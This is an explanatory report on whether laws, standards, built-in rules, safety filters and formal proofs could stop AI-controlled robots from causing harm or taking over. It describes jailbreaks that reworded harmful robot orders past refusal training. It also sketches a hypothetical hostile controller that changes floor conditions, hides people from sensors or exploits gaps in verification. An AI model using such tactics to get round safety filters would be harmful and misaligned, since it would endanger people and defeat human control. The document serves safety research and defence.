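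A rule in section 1.2.1 of Annex III is more relevant to a takeover. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not cause it to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". For a warehouse robot, the maker could define the task as moving boxes and the space as an area on a map, then use separate hardware to stop the robot at the boundary, so that it could not travel to a power station, for example. But the maker writes the definition, and a company that sells a household humanoid might define the robot's task as doing whatever chores the owner requests, anywhere in the home. The rule prevents less when the definition is wider, and it limits only one machine at a time.

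Several other requirements would make a takeover harder, though lawmakers wrote them to prevent injuries:

- People must be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create danger, including while it learns.
- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command.
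- The machine must record any intervention in its software, and it must be able to show which safety-relevant software it is running.

These rules describe results and leave the maker to work out how to achieve them. The regulation's requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet one, the maker must come as close as possible. This is reasonable for noise or vibration, where almost meeting the target is nearly as good as meeting it. It is less reassuring for a rule that people must always be able to correct a machine, because the law cannot guarantee this for a very capable controller if engineers do not know how to achieve it.

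The rules also cover changes after the sale. According to the preamble, the maker's risk assessment should include any software updates the maker foresees when it sells the robot, as well as any intended change in the robot's behaviour. Anyone who later makes an unforeseen change that adds a hazard and calls for new guards or similar protection must assess the machine again. An update that makes the controller much better at planning might not require a new assessment, because the same fence and sensors would still prevent injuries.

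### Will the new AI rules close the gap?

Lawmakers originally intended machinery to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In July 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

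Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, criticise this change in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never applies the emergency brake. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They argue that technical standards cannot fill the gap that remains until 2028, because a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

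The delay is less serious than it sounds, because the AI Act's high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply, and the Omnibus postponed them to the same date for AI in other regulated products. EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks in Europe, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the existing safety requirements for machines remain in full force in the meantime. A fairer concern, which Ståhl and Romani also raise, is that nobody knows how fully the safeguards will be kept in the transfer.

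Even a complete transfer would leave much of the takeover problem unsolved. The AI Act's requirements, such as human oversight, risk management and cybersecurity, would help. But the new rules will apply to AI that serves as a safety component or is itself a product under the regulation. A maker could argue that a robot's main controller is neither, just an ordinary component of a larger machine.

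### Which robots do the rules cover?

Many robots fall outside the Machinery Regulation. It excludes weapons and machines designed for the military or police, along with most road vehicles and means of transport by air, water and rail. Driverless cars are therefore excluded, but a robot arm mounted on a lorry is covered. Many household appliances and some laboratory machines are also exempt. In the preamble, the European Union explains that weapons already have their own law and that the regulation concerns the risks of what machines do, not the risks of transport. Other laws apply to cars and aircraft, but an engineer assessing the danger from all the robots in a city would have to combine several sets of laws, each written for a different kind of accident.

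The standards are just as divided. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, covers industrial robots and excludes military, police, medical, service and consumer robots. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety*, the revision adds cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as cybersecurity affects the robot's safety. On 7 September 2026 the EU recognised both parts of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards under the old Machinery Directive, four months before the new regulation replaces it.

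A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots in homes and in places open to the public, such as shops. The current edition dates from 2014, when few people expected a home robot to follow spoken instructions. The new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft awaiting approval. It will include conditions for physical contact between robots and people.

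Humanoids in factories do not yet have a suitable standard. *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, a proposal published by the British standards body BSI, explains why ISO needed a new one. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, ISO 13482 does not apply in industry, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that need power to keep their balance.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap but is still a committee draft. It will apply only in workplaces that restrict public access, and a second part will cover how companies install and use the robots. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work on the standard began in July 2025 and should take three years. If that schedule holds, the standard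 will appear about eighteen months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect.

A maker can still sell a walking humanoid in the meantime, but it must show in its own way that the robot meets the legal requirements. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that no harmonised standard fully covered such a machine. It added that the right standard depends on the robot's task, so the same humanoid may come under one standard on a production line and another in a hotel lobby. This is awkward for general-purpose robots, since their main appeal is that they can change jobs. Sárosi also found that research on humanoid safety has been slow to take up the key safety standards.

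Chinese rules may matter more for humanoids, since Chinese companies make most of them. In August 2026 China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including rules for giving each robot a unique identifier (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). On 2 December the ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory national standards, including some on electrical and mechanical safety and one on ethical design. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) describes the ethical design standard, which would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot, ask before intimate physical contact and avoid encouraging emotional dependence.

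Machine safety engineers do not usually assess harms like emotional dependence, so the Chinese plan shows that a government can write other kinds of harm into a compulsory product standard. A standard could also address loss of control, for example by requiring makers to limit how many robots one controller can direct. The provisions that 周 and 张 list do not include such a limit, but they do include an unalterable code for each robot, which could help the authorities identify the robots in a fleet that misbehaved.

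## Can rules of conduct be built into a robot?

Standards and laws bind the people who make robots. A more direct idea is to give the robots themselves rules that they must follow, and its best-known version comes from fiction. In Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story "Runaround", robots have to obey the Three Laws of Robotics:

1. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.
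2. It must obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov's stories are often about gaps in these laws. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury has orders to fetch fuel from a dangerous place. It approaches the fuel to obey the Second Law, then retreats to protect itself under the Third, so it runs in circles until a person walks into danger and the First Law overrides both.

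### The trouble with the Three Laws

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that a robot that followed the First Law strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because a surgeon has to cut the patient. The case is harder if the patient is bleeding internally and has a 60% chance of dying without an operation and a 5% chance of dying from it.

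Asimov's First Law forbids a robot both to hurt people and to stand by while they get hurt. If a robot surgeon's patient needs an operation, cutting injures her and waiting lets her come to harm, so both choices break the law. A human surgeon would compare the risks and operate, but the law gives no way to compare harms. The robot must also recognise the patient as human, although surgical drapes hide all but a patch of skin. If another patient is a brain-dead organ donor, a camera can't show whether the law protects him. The law also sets no limit on "through inaction", so a robot that spends three hours operating could break it by failing to prevent harm to someone else in the hospital or in another city.

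If the patient is awake and refuses the operation, the robot must still operate, because obeying her order would let her come to harm, which the First Law forbids.

This result matters most for a takeover. People choose to smoke, climb mountains and fight wars, and a robot that took the First Law literally would have to stop them all. With enough power, it could do this most thoroughly by taking such decisions away from people. In Asimov's later fiction, robots do govern whole planets, and he added a law that protects humanity as a whole. One of his robots admits that it could never apply this law, because humanity is an abstraction. But without the inaction clause, as Asimov describes, a robot could let go of a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it could catch the weight, and then decide not to.

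Putting obedience first would not work either. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (2017), the researchers Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz imagine a robot carrying olive oil to the dining table. Its distracted owner tells it to pour while it is still beside the hot stove, and it starts a fire. Briggs and Scheutz had a small humanoid robot check, before obeying, whether it could do the task, whether it owed the person obedience and whether the action would cause needless damage. Near the edge of a table, the robot refused to walk forward because its sensors found no support ahead. When a person promised to catch it, it walked off the edge. The person did, but the robot had no way to check the promise.

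### Rules in plain language

In 2009, roboticists objected that Asimov's Three Laws are in English and asked "how the heck do you program that?" Foundation models have removed this obstacle because they can read English. Engineers can write a set of rules for such a model, called a constitution. They can put it at the start of the model's instructions or use it in training, where the model criticises and revises its own answers according to the rules.

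Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had AI models write constitutions for robots. Given a photograph of an ordinary home or office, one model proposed a dangerous change to the scene, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator drew it. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, along with rules against the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. The researchers merged the rules, leaving out any that repeated or contradicted others. A model then looked for situations in which a rule would give the wrong answer and amended the rule. Asimov's First Law, for example, gained an instruction to minimise harm.

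The team's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model can tell good instructions from bad ones. The model reads or sees a situation and judges whether an instruction is undesirable or breaks the constitution. The researchers compare its answers with people's judgements, and guessing would score about 50%. In a hostile version, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution.

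| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people, normal test | Agreement, hostile test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The constitutions helped mainly in the hostile test. In the normal test, the best one added only four percentage points, though it is as long as a short novel (about 300,000 characters). Amendments could also make a constitution less effective, and ten rounds of them cut the Three Laws' average to 67.7%. The hostile test is also milder than it sounds, because the researchers told the model to keep following its constitution, and a controller whose goals conflict with the rules might not follow them.

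One question in the benchmark describes a superintelligent AI with robot bodies and orders to make as many paper clips as possible. The model must say whether the AI should take over the world's economy or use a reasonable amount of resources. A model that chooses the second answer can identify the answer people prefer, but it might still act differently when it controls robots. The same caution applies to *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws its questions from science fiction. With a constitution, a model's judgements matched people's preferences 95.8% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the fictional machines' decisions.

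Sermanet and colleagues accept that no constitution can be perfect, because nobody can foresee every situation. In a live demonstration, their system objected to someone cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items.

Models are also worse at respecting a particular robot's limits than at recognising danger in a written description. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on a second version of the benchmark. The three strongest identified the most likely injury in a written scene 92.3% of the time on average. The researchers then stated a robot's limits, for example that each arm could lift 10 kg, and asked models to point out the objects in a picture that it could safely handle. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After training on 200 further examples, one model broke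 them less often than any of the others.

Those models are now more than a year old. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks while another model controls its movements. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it follows physical safety instructions better than its predecessor and competing models. The company also introduced a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This is closer to real conduct than a quiz, but it still measures only how a model behaves during a test.

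### Why is refusal harder for a robot than for a chatbot?

A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb no matter who asks, but a robot often cannot tell from an order alone whether to refuse. Pouring from a kettle, for example, is safe over a mug but not over a child's hand. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), says robots need to recognise when "a reasonable request becomes dangerous because of what's in the room". A list of forbidden requests is therefore not enough, and a robot that refused every request that could ever be dangerous would be unable to do ordinary kitchen tasks.

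Model makers have mostly trained their systems to refuse harmful requests for text. Barez, of Oxford, and colleagues in the United States tested whether this training still protects people when the model controls a robot. It stopped openly malicious orders but failed against attacks that disguised their purpose. In April 2026 a team from Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, including Barez and Pappas, used such attacks to argue in *Science Robotics* that safety training for chatbots is dangerously inadequate for robots.

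*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a language model that planned a robot's actions. In simulation, the model complied with 1.3% of openly harmful orders, such as to block an emergency exit or hit a bystander, and with 92.3% after an automated attack reworded them. On a real wheeled robot, the figures were 0% and 100%. The model had evidently learned to refuse certain kinds of request but not to avoid the harm itself.

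The *Science Robotics* team recommends clearer constitutions, training data about physical safety, and checks at several stages between an order and the robot's movement. Barez also wants safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

### Rules that a separate program enforces

Ravichandran and colleagues built such a check, called RoboGuard. It uses temporal logic, a notation for exact statements about what must happen over time. For example, if G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not", then G ¬go(room 3) means that the robot must never go to room 3. An ordinary program can compare a plan with this formula without knowing why the room is off limits. RoboGuard works in five steps:

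1. The designer writes a few general rules, such as not harming anyone, and lists the actions the robot can take.
2. While it works, the robot keeps a map of the places, objects and people around it.
3. A language model applies each rule to the map and writes formulas for the present situation. It never sees the user's orders, which makes it hard for a user to talk it out of a rule.
4. A conventional program translates the controller's plan into the same notation and checks it.
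5. If the plan satisfies the formulas, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the program substitutes a plan that does.

In simulation, RoboGuard cut the attack success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot still completed every safe task. When attackers could see the map and RoboGuard's internal workings, 5.2% of attacks succeeded. On the real robot, none of 35 harmful orders succeeded.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final steps always produce a plan that satisfies the formulas, whatever the controller proposes. The proof does not cover the formulas themselves, which a language model generates, and the failures arose there. Some tests, for instance, required the model to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one trial, the map showed no people, so RoboGuard imposed no restrictions until the robot found someone.

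Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe a stricter system called SafeGate, which examines an order before the robot plans anything. A language model lists the hazards that could come from the task, the surroundings or the person the robot is serving. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template of preventive conditions that people wrote in advance. A fixed program rejects the order if a severe hazard is unavoidable. If important information is missing or no template fits, it asks a person. Otherwise, it approves the order and turns the templates into a "contract" of conditions for the task. SafeGate checks the plan against this contract before the robot moves. If the robot breaks a condition while working, SafeGate halts it, and the planner cannot override the halt.

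On a benchmark of 230 tasks, SafeGate approved none of the 100 unsafe orders and 92.8% of the safe ones. A language model without this structure also approved no unsafe orders, but it approved only 51.8% of the safe ones. RoboGuard approved 39 of the unsafe orders, far more than expected from its designers' own tests. Those tests covered seven kinds of obvious harm, while many dangers in the new benchmark depended on details the order left out, such as the contents of a bottle. SafeGate's perfect score on unsafe orders should also be treated with caution, because the same team built the system and the benchmark. SafeGate also asked for clarification on only 28.3% of the ambiguous orders.

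Neither system is likely to stop the takeover in the imagined port city. SafeGate checks for situations that expose a person to harm, and a robot standing in a substation doorway at night may not endanger anyone. A designer could add a rule against blocking doorways, and both systems could enforce it. But the controller also edited a database to change who may order goods, without moving a robot. A program that checks one robot's physical plan would not detect that change.

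### What would China's ethics standard require?

China plans to make some rules of conduct compulsory for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry proposed an ethics standard that includes the rules on identity, intimate contact and emotional dependence described earlier. 周 and 张 report that the standard would also let users switch off a robot's emotional mode with one press. Most of the other listed requirements concern data. The standard would require informed consent, automatic protection in private settings, encryption of biometric data and permanent erasure of a scrapped robot's data.

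The tamper-proof code on each robot is meant to let investigators trace an ethics incident to whoever is responsible, according to *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026). The manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the standard. The public can comment from 3 to 9 December, but only on the plan, because the detailed text is still to come.

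The published outline does not mention refusing harmful orders or letting a person override the robot. The eight companion standards, on subjects such as mechanical safety and data recording, may cover part of this. *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that guidelines issued two days earlier by China's science ministry ask for controllability and human oversight. But those are principles for researchers, whereas the industry ministry's standard would bind manufacturers.

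### Learned and enforced rules

A rule in a constitution works only if the controller applies it. The same network interprets the rule and chooses the actions, so if its judgement or aims are wrong, nothing else stops it from breaking the rule.

Google DeepMind is cautious about the rules its models learn. Gemini Robotics ER 2 stops a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. Yet the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids customers from using the model for safety-critical work. By contrast, a laser scanner wired to the brakes can get a safety rating because it only has to measure distance.

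An enforced rule holds regardless of the controller's goals, provided that the enforcing program has correct information and the controller cannot change or bypass that program. LeCun's guardrails only partly meet these conditions. They are fixed in the planner, but they rely on a learned model's predictions. RoboGuard is also not fully independent of the planner it checks. In the tests, the planner and the model that wrote RoboGuard's formulas both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a single flaw in GPT-4o could have affected both.

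Narrow rules are the easiest to enforce. A program can check whether a robot has left a fenced area, and engineers can sometimes prove that the check works. To forbid a takeover in a form that hardware can enforce, designers have to break the ban into narrow limits, because no program can simply measure whether a robot is helping to take control of a city. These limits might cover where each robot may go, how many robots one controller may direct, and who may change the safety software. A capable controller would then look for a route to power that none of the limits covers.

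## Can a robot be proved safe?

A rule is only as reliable as the program that enforces it. Engineers can test that program, but tests cover only the situations they try. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification in every situation that a model of the machine and its surroundings allows.

### Specification, model and proof

Suppose a robot arm works behind a fence with a gate, and its designers want to prove that the motor never runs while the gate is open. They need three things:

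- *A specification* states exactly what must or must not happen. Here it says that the gate is never open while the motor is on.
- *A model* describes everything the machine can do. The gate is open or closed and the motor is on or off, which gives four states. The machine starts closed and off. The start button works only when the gate is closed, and opening the gate cuts the power at once.
- *A proof* shows that nothing the model allows can break the specification. From "closed, off" the machine can go to "closed, on" or "open, off". From "closed, on" it can go to "closed, off" or, if someone opens the gate, to "open, off". From "open, off" it can only go back to "closed, off". No step leads to "open, on", so the proof is complete.

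A program called a model checker can make the same search through millions of states. Speed and position vary continuously, so nobody can list all their values, and engineers instead prove that the machine starts in a safe state and that every possible step from a safe state leads to another safe state. No method can settle such questions for every possible program, but engineers can choose designs simple enough to verify.

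The proof for the gate holds for any sequence of actions, however long or strange. This helps against a capable opponent, because a controller that presses the start button a billion times gets no further than one that presses it once. But the switch that cuts the power can weld shut, and the model has no state for that. If it did weld shut, the motor would run with the gate open, even though the proof contains no error.

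*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of AI safety research priorities drawn up after a conference, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof settles only the first question, so even a perfectly verified gate in this example will not protect people if they can climb the fence.

### A small filter behind a large controller

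The obvious part of a robot to verify is its controller, which is now often a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. In principle, a solver can check whether any input describing a dangerous situation would make the network choose a forbidden action. If it proves that none would, the network is safe in that respect. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, explain that this problem is NP-complete, which means the work can grow explosively with the size of the network. Existing tools can handle only networks far smaller than a foundation model.

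Engineers therefore usually leave the controller unverified and place a safety filter between it and the motors. The filter is a small program that checks each command and blocks or corrects the unsafe ones. It can be simple because it needs no information about the task.

Many filters rely on a control barrier function. Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as positions and speeds. The designer chooses a function h so that h(x) ≥ 0 in safe states and h(x) < 0 in unsafe ones. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

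dh/dt ≥ −αh, for some fixed α > 0.

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes. When h is large, the robot is far from danger and h is allowed to fall quickly. As h shrinks, it must fall more slowly, and at zero it must not fall at all. If the condition always holds, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

For example, a robot that can change speed instantly might have to stay at least 0.5 m from a person standing still. If d is the distance between them, the designer can set h = d − 0.5. When the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 m/s from 2.5 m away, at 1 m/s from 1.5 m away and at 0.1 m/s from 0.6 m away. At 0.5 m it must stop. If the controller commands 1.8 m/s at a distance of 1.5 m, the filter substitutes 1 m/s, the nearest permitted speed.

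Real robots need time and distance to stop. The designer can therefore define h as the distance that would remain if the robot began an emergency stop now. Suppose the robot is moving towards a person at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.2 s to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². It travels 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 m before the brakes act and 1.5²/(2 × 3) = 0.375 m while they do, so it needs 0.675 m. If the person is 2 m away, h is 1.325 m. The designer must also prove that every safe state has at least one permitted command. Here full braking is always permitted, because h stays constant during an emergency stop.

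The proof depends on the numbers in the model:

| Situation | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| As in the model | 0.675 m |
| A slippery floor halves the braking to 1.5 m/s² | 1.05 m |
| The robot takes 0.5 s to react | 1.125 m |
| The person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s | 1.375 m |

On the slippery floor, a filter designed for a dry one may not brake the robot until the person is 0.675 m away. The robot then hits the person at about 1.06 m/s. The designers can redo the proof for the slippery floor, but the robot will then have to keep further away from people on every floor, and the new proof still won't hold on ice.

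The filter protects people from whatever commands the controller sends, but a controller that works against the filter could change the conditions the filter depends on. It could spill oil, pick up a load that makes braking slower, or park where a shelf hides people from the sensors. A designer who is worried about the controller, and not only about accidents, therefore has to consider how slippery the controller could make the floor rather than how slippery floors usually are.

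### What have engineers proved about real robots?

Corsi and colleagues built FEARL, a system in which the last stage of the controller is small enough to verify. A large model condenses the camera images and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The last stage, a network with two layers of 32 units, combines this list with readings from safety sensors to select the action. In the indoor tests, the readings were 11 laser distances covering the half-circle in front of the robot, and the actions were to turn left, turn right or go forward.

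The researchers verified the small network for every list the large model could send, so the result does not depend on the large model's inputs, hallucinations or goals. Training did not make the small network safe for every input, so a verification program divided the possible inputs into a certified region and a remainder. In the certified region, the robot carries out the network's choice directly. For the remaining inputs, a filter that the paper calls a shield replaces any unsafe action.

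| Test | Share of inputs certified | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-dimensional world | 99.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Indoor robot, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Real indoor robot | 77.1% | 27.8% | 0% |

All but the last of these tests were simulated. The last used a Hello Robot Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, which made 18 runs with the shield. It reached its goal in 61.1% of runs both with and without the shield, so the shield prevented collisions without making the robot less useful. In the simulation with the vision-language-action model, however, the shield cut the success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%.

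The word "certified" promises less than it seems to. In the simulations, the verification program aimed for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region was actually unsafe. Corsi and colleagues show that the resulting rate of violations is at most

0.005 × (certified share) × (peak density),

where the peak density measures how heavily the robot concentrates on its most frequent situations. If the indoor robot with the custom model met all situations equally often, the density would be 1 and the limit about 0.4%. If a controller kept the robot within one two-hundredth of the possible situations, the density would be at least 200 and the limit at least 79%, which is hardly a guarantee. An ordinary controller has no reason to seek out the flaws in the certificate, but a hostile one does. Designers could close this gap by running the shield all the time, at the cost of more computing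 at every step.

FEARL also covers only rules that the safety sensors can check, and those sensors must be properly calibrated. For example, a laser scanner cannot enforce a rule against putting a glass near the edge of a table. The researchers leave rules about several robots to future work, so FEARL would not stop the robots in the imagined port city from jointly blocking every substation.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, verified a simpler safeguard for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. Their robot was an AgileX Scout Mini, a small four-wheeled machine that runs on ROS, a widely used set of robot software. They required it to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. A separate program monitors the laser readings and sends a stop signal if something is too close. Another program then replaces every movement command with a speed of zero.

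The team proved a statement about each program. For the monitoring program, a model checker confirmed the formula

G(too_close → F stopped),

where G again means "at every moment" and F means "eventually". Whenever the program believes that the robot is too close to something, it will eventually believe that the robot has stopped. For the program that replaces the commands, the team proved that it lets through only zero speed after a stop signal. That proof concerns a model of the program's logic, since the program itself is in another language.

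The formula uses "eventually" in place of "immediately" because the model checker could not handle explicit times. With the reaction time and brakes of the earlier example, a robot moving faster than about 0.21 m/s could not stop within 5 cm, but the formula would still hold. The formula also refers to the program's beliefs. The program adds the belief "stopped" after it sends the stop signal, so it could hold that belief while the wheels were still turning.

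In simulation and in a laboratory with cones and barrels, the robot stopped. But the monitor and the controller shared a laser scanner and a computer, and nobody had verified the operating system, the sensors or ROS. Benjumea and colleagues say the finished design should separate the monitor from the controller. They also point out that stopping is not always safe, for instance beside a hazard.

### Could every powerful machine carry a proof?

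Some researchers want to use proofs to guard against AI far more capable than people. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that mathematics limits even a superintelligence, because no machine can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. People would only have to check the machine's proof, not understand its reasoning, and checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes some work, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97.

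Their main device is the "provable contract", in which secure hardware checks an action against a specification before allowing it. For a drone, it could work like this:

1. The designers store the specification, such as a list of places where the drone may fly, in tamper-resistant hardware between the controller and the motors.
2. The controller proposes a flight and supplies a proof that the flight meets the specification.
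3. The hardware checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the motors receive power. Otherwise the drone stays on the ground.

A "meta-contract" would control who may change the specification, for example by requiring a vote. The same method would apply to AI chips, which would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of these programs to be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify. AI would discover useful methods and rewrite them in a form that people can check.

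The proposal would work well against a controller that argues, flatters or lies, since the hardware responds only to valid proofs. But people must write the specification. The two authors set aside how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct" and recommend starting with easier problems, such as proving that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general framework. The group includes Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro. A system is "guaranteed safe" in their sense if it has a quantitative guarantee based on these parts:

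- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation; and
- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can be an upper limit on a probability, such as a chance of injury below one in a million per year. The definition also requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. A model for injuries from one warehouse robot might cover a single building, but a model for a takeover would have to cover companies, governments and the people in them.

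A simple inequality shows how much depends on the model:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong).

Suppose the verifier proves that the first term is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance (an invented figure) that the model omits something important. The total can then be just over 1%, and a better proof would barely reduce it. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest using several world models and specifications at once. They also accept that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally.

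### Can a proof reach the physical world?

Critics of both proposals object that a proof applies to symbols, and nobody can completely describe in symbols the world in which a robot acts. A drone maker would profit enormously from a proof that its drones can never hurt anyone, but no drone comes with one. Engineers verified some of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which could rule out certain bugs but not a broken part or a bad landing. The critics add that a proof about a design does not show that a particular machine matches it, so someone still has to inspect the machine for faulty chips and hidden back doors.

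Omohundro replies that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they do not need to verify arbitrary ones. Bridge builders use tested rules, know when those rules apply and leave a safety margin, instead of simulating every atom. A computer could check that a design follows the rules. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood bridges better.

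He also points out that a proof can establish limits on a system's behaviour without predicting all of it. For example, the total energy of a weight on a frictionless spring, E = ½mv² + ½kx², never changes, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from the centre. With E = 1 joule and k = 200 newtons per metre, the limit is 10 cm. Robot designers can use similar limits, for instance by fitting a motor that cannot supply enough energy to break a bone. It is much less clear what quantity could provide such a limit in a model of a city.

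Manheim's *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* defends a narrower claim. A driverless car could combine a verified operating system, sensors with known failure rates and a set of traffic rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. An unverified neural network would drive, and verified code would block any action that broke the rules. The proof would show that the car does not cause accidents, provided that its sensors work and others obey the law. Others could still crash into the car, which no design could fully prevent.

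This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks proofs are useless outside software. It works because lawmakers and drivers have spent a century deciding what careful driving means. Manheim accepts that people would first have to develop a comparable definition of safety for the risks of AI acting on its own.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, supports formal verification but thinks researchers overstate what it can do. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that writing a world model and specification doesn't solve the safety problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone must still show that the model matches reality, and might do better to study the threats directly. Hatfield-Dodds also predicts that explicit, verifiable code will not match neural networks at the tasks they do best, so people will keep using the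 networks.

The proof about braking is still useful because it replaces a vague question, whether the robot will hit someone, with things an engineer can measure: how fast the robot reacts, how well it brakes and how far away its sensors can detect a person. A proof about a takeover would replace one vague question with others just as vague, such as whether the model includes every way a machine could influence a government.

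The history of one large research programme supports the modest view. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI, a programme designed by Dalrymple. It aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on such a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on verification tools and on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also moved £18 million from training AI models to verification tools because it expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025).

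### What do cheap proofs change?

Until recently, proofs about software were too expensive for most projects. The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a kernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and keeps programs from interfering with one another. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that its proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, for 8,700 lines of code. Ammann reports that in a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

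AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented a computer-checked proof of that famous theorem. Anthropic's model Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, largely on its own. A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described similar work on ordinary software. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

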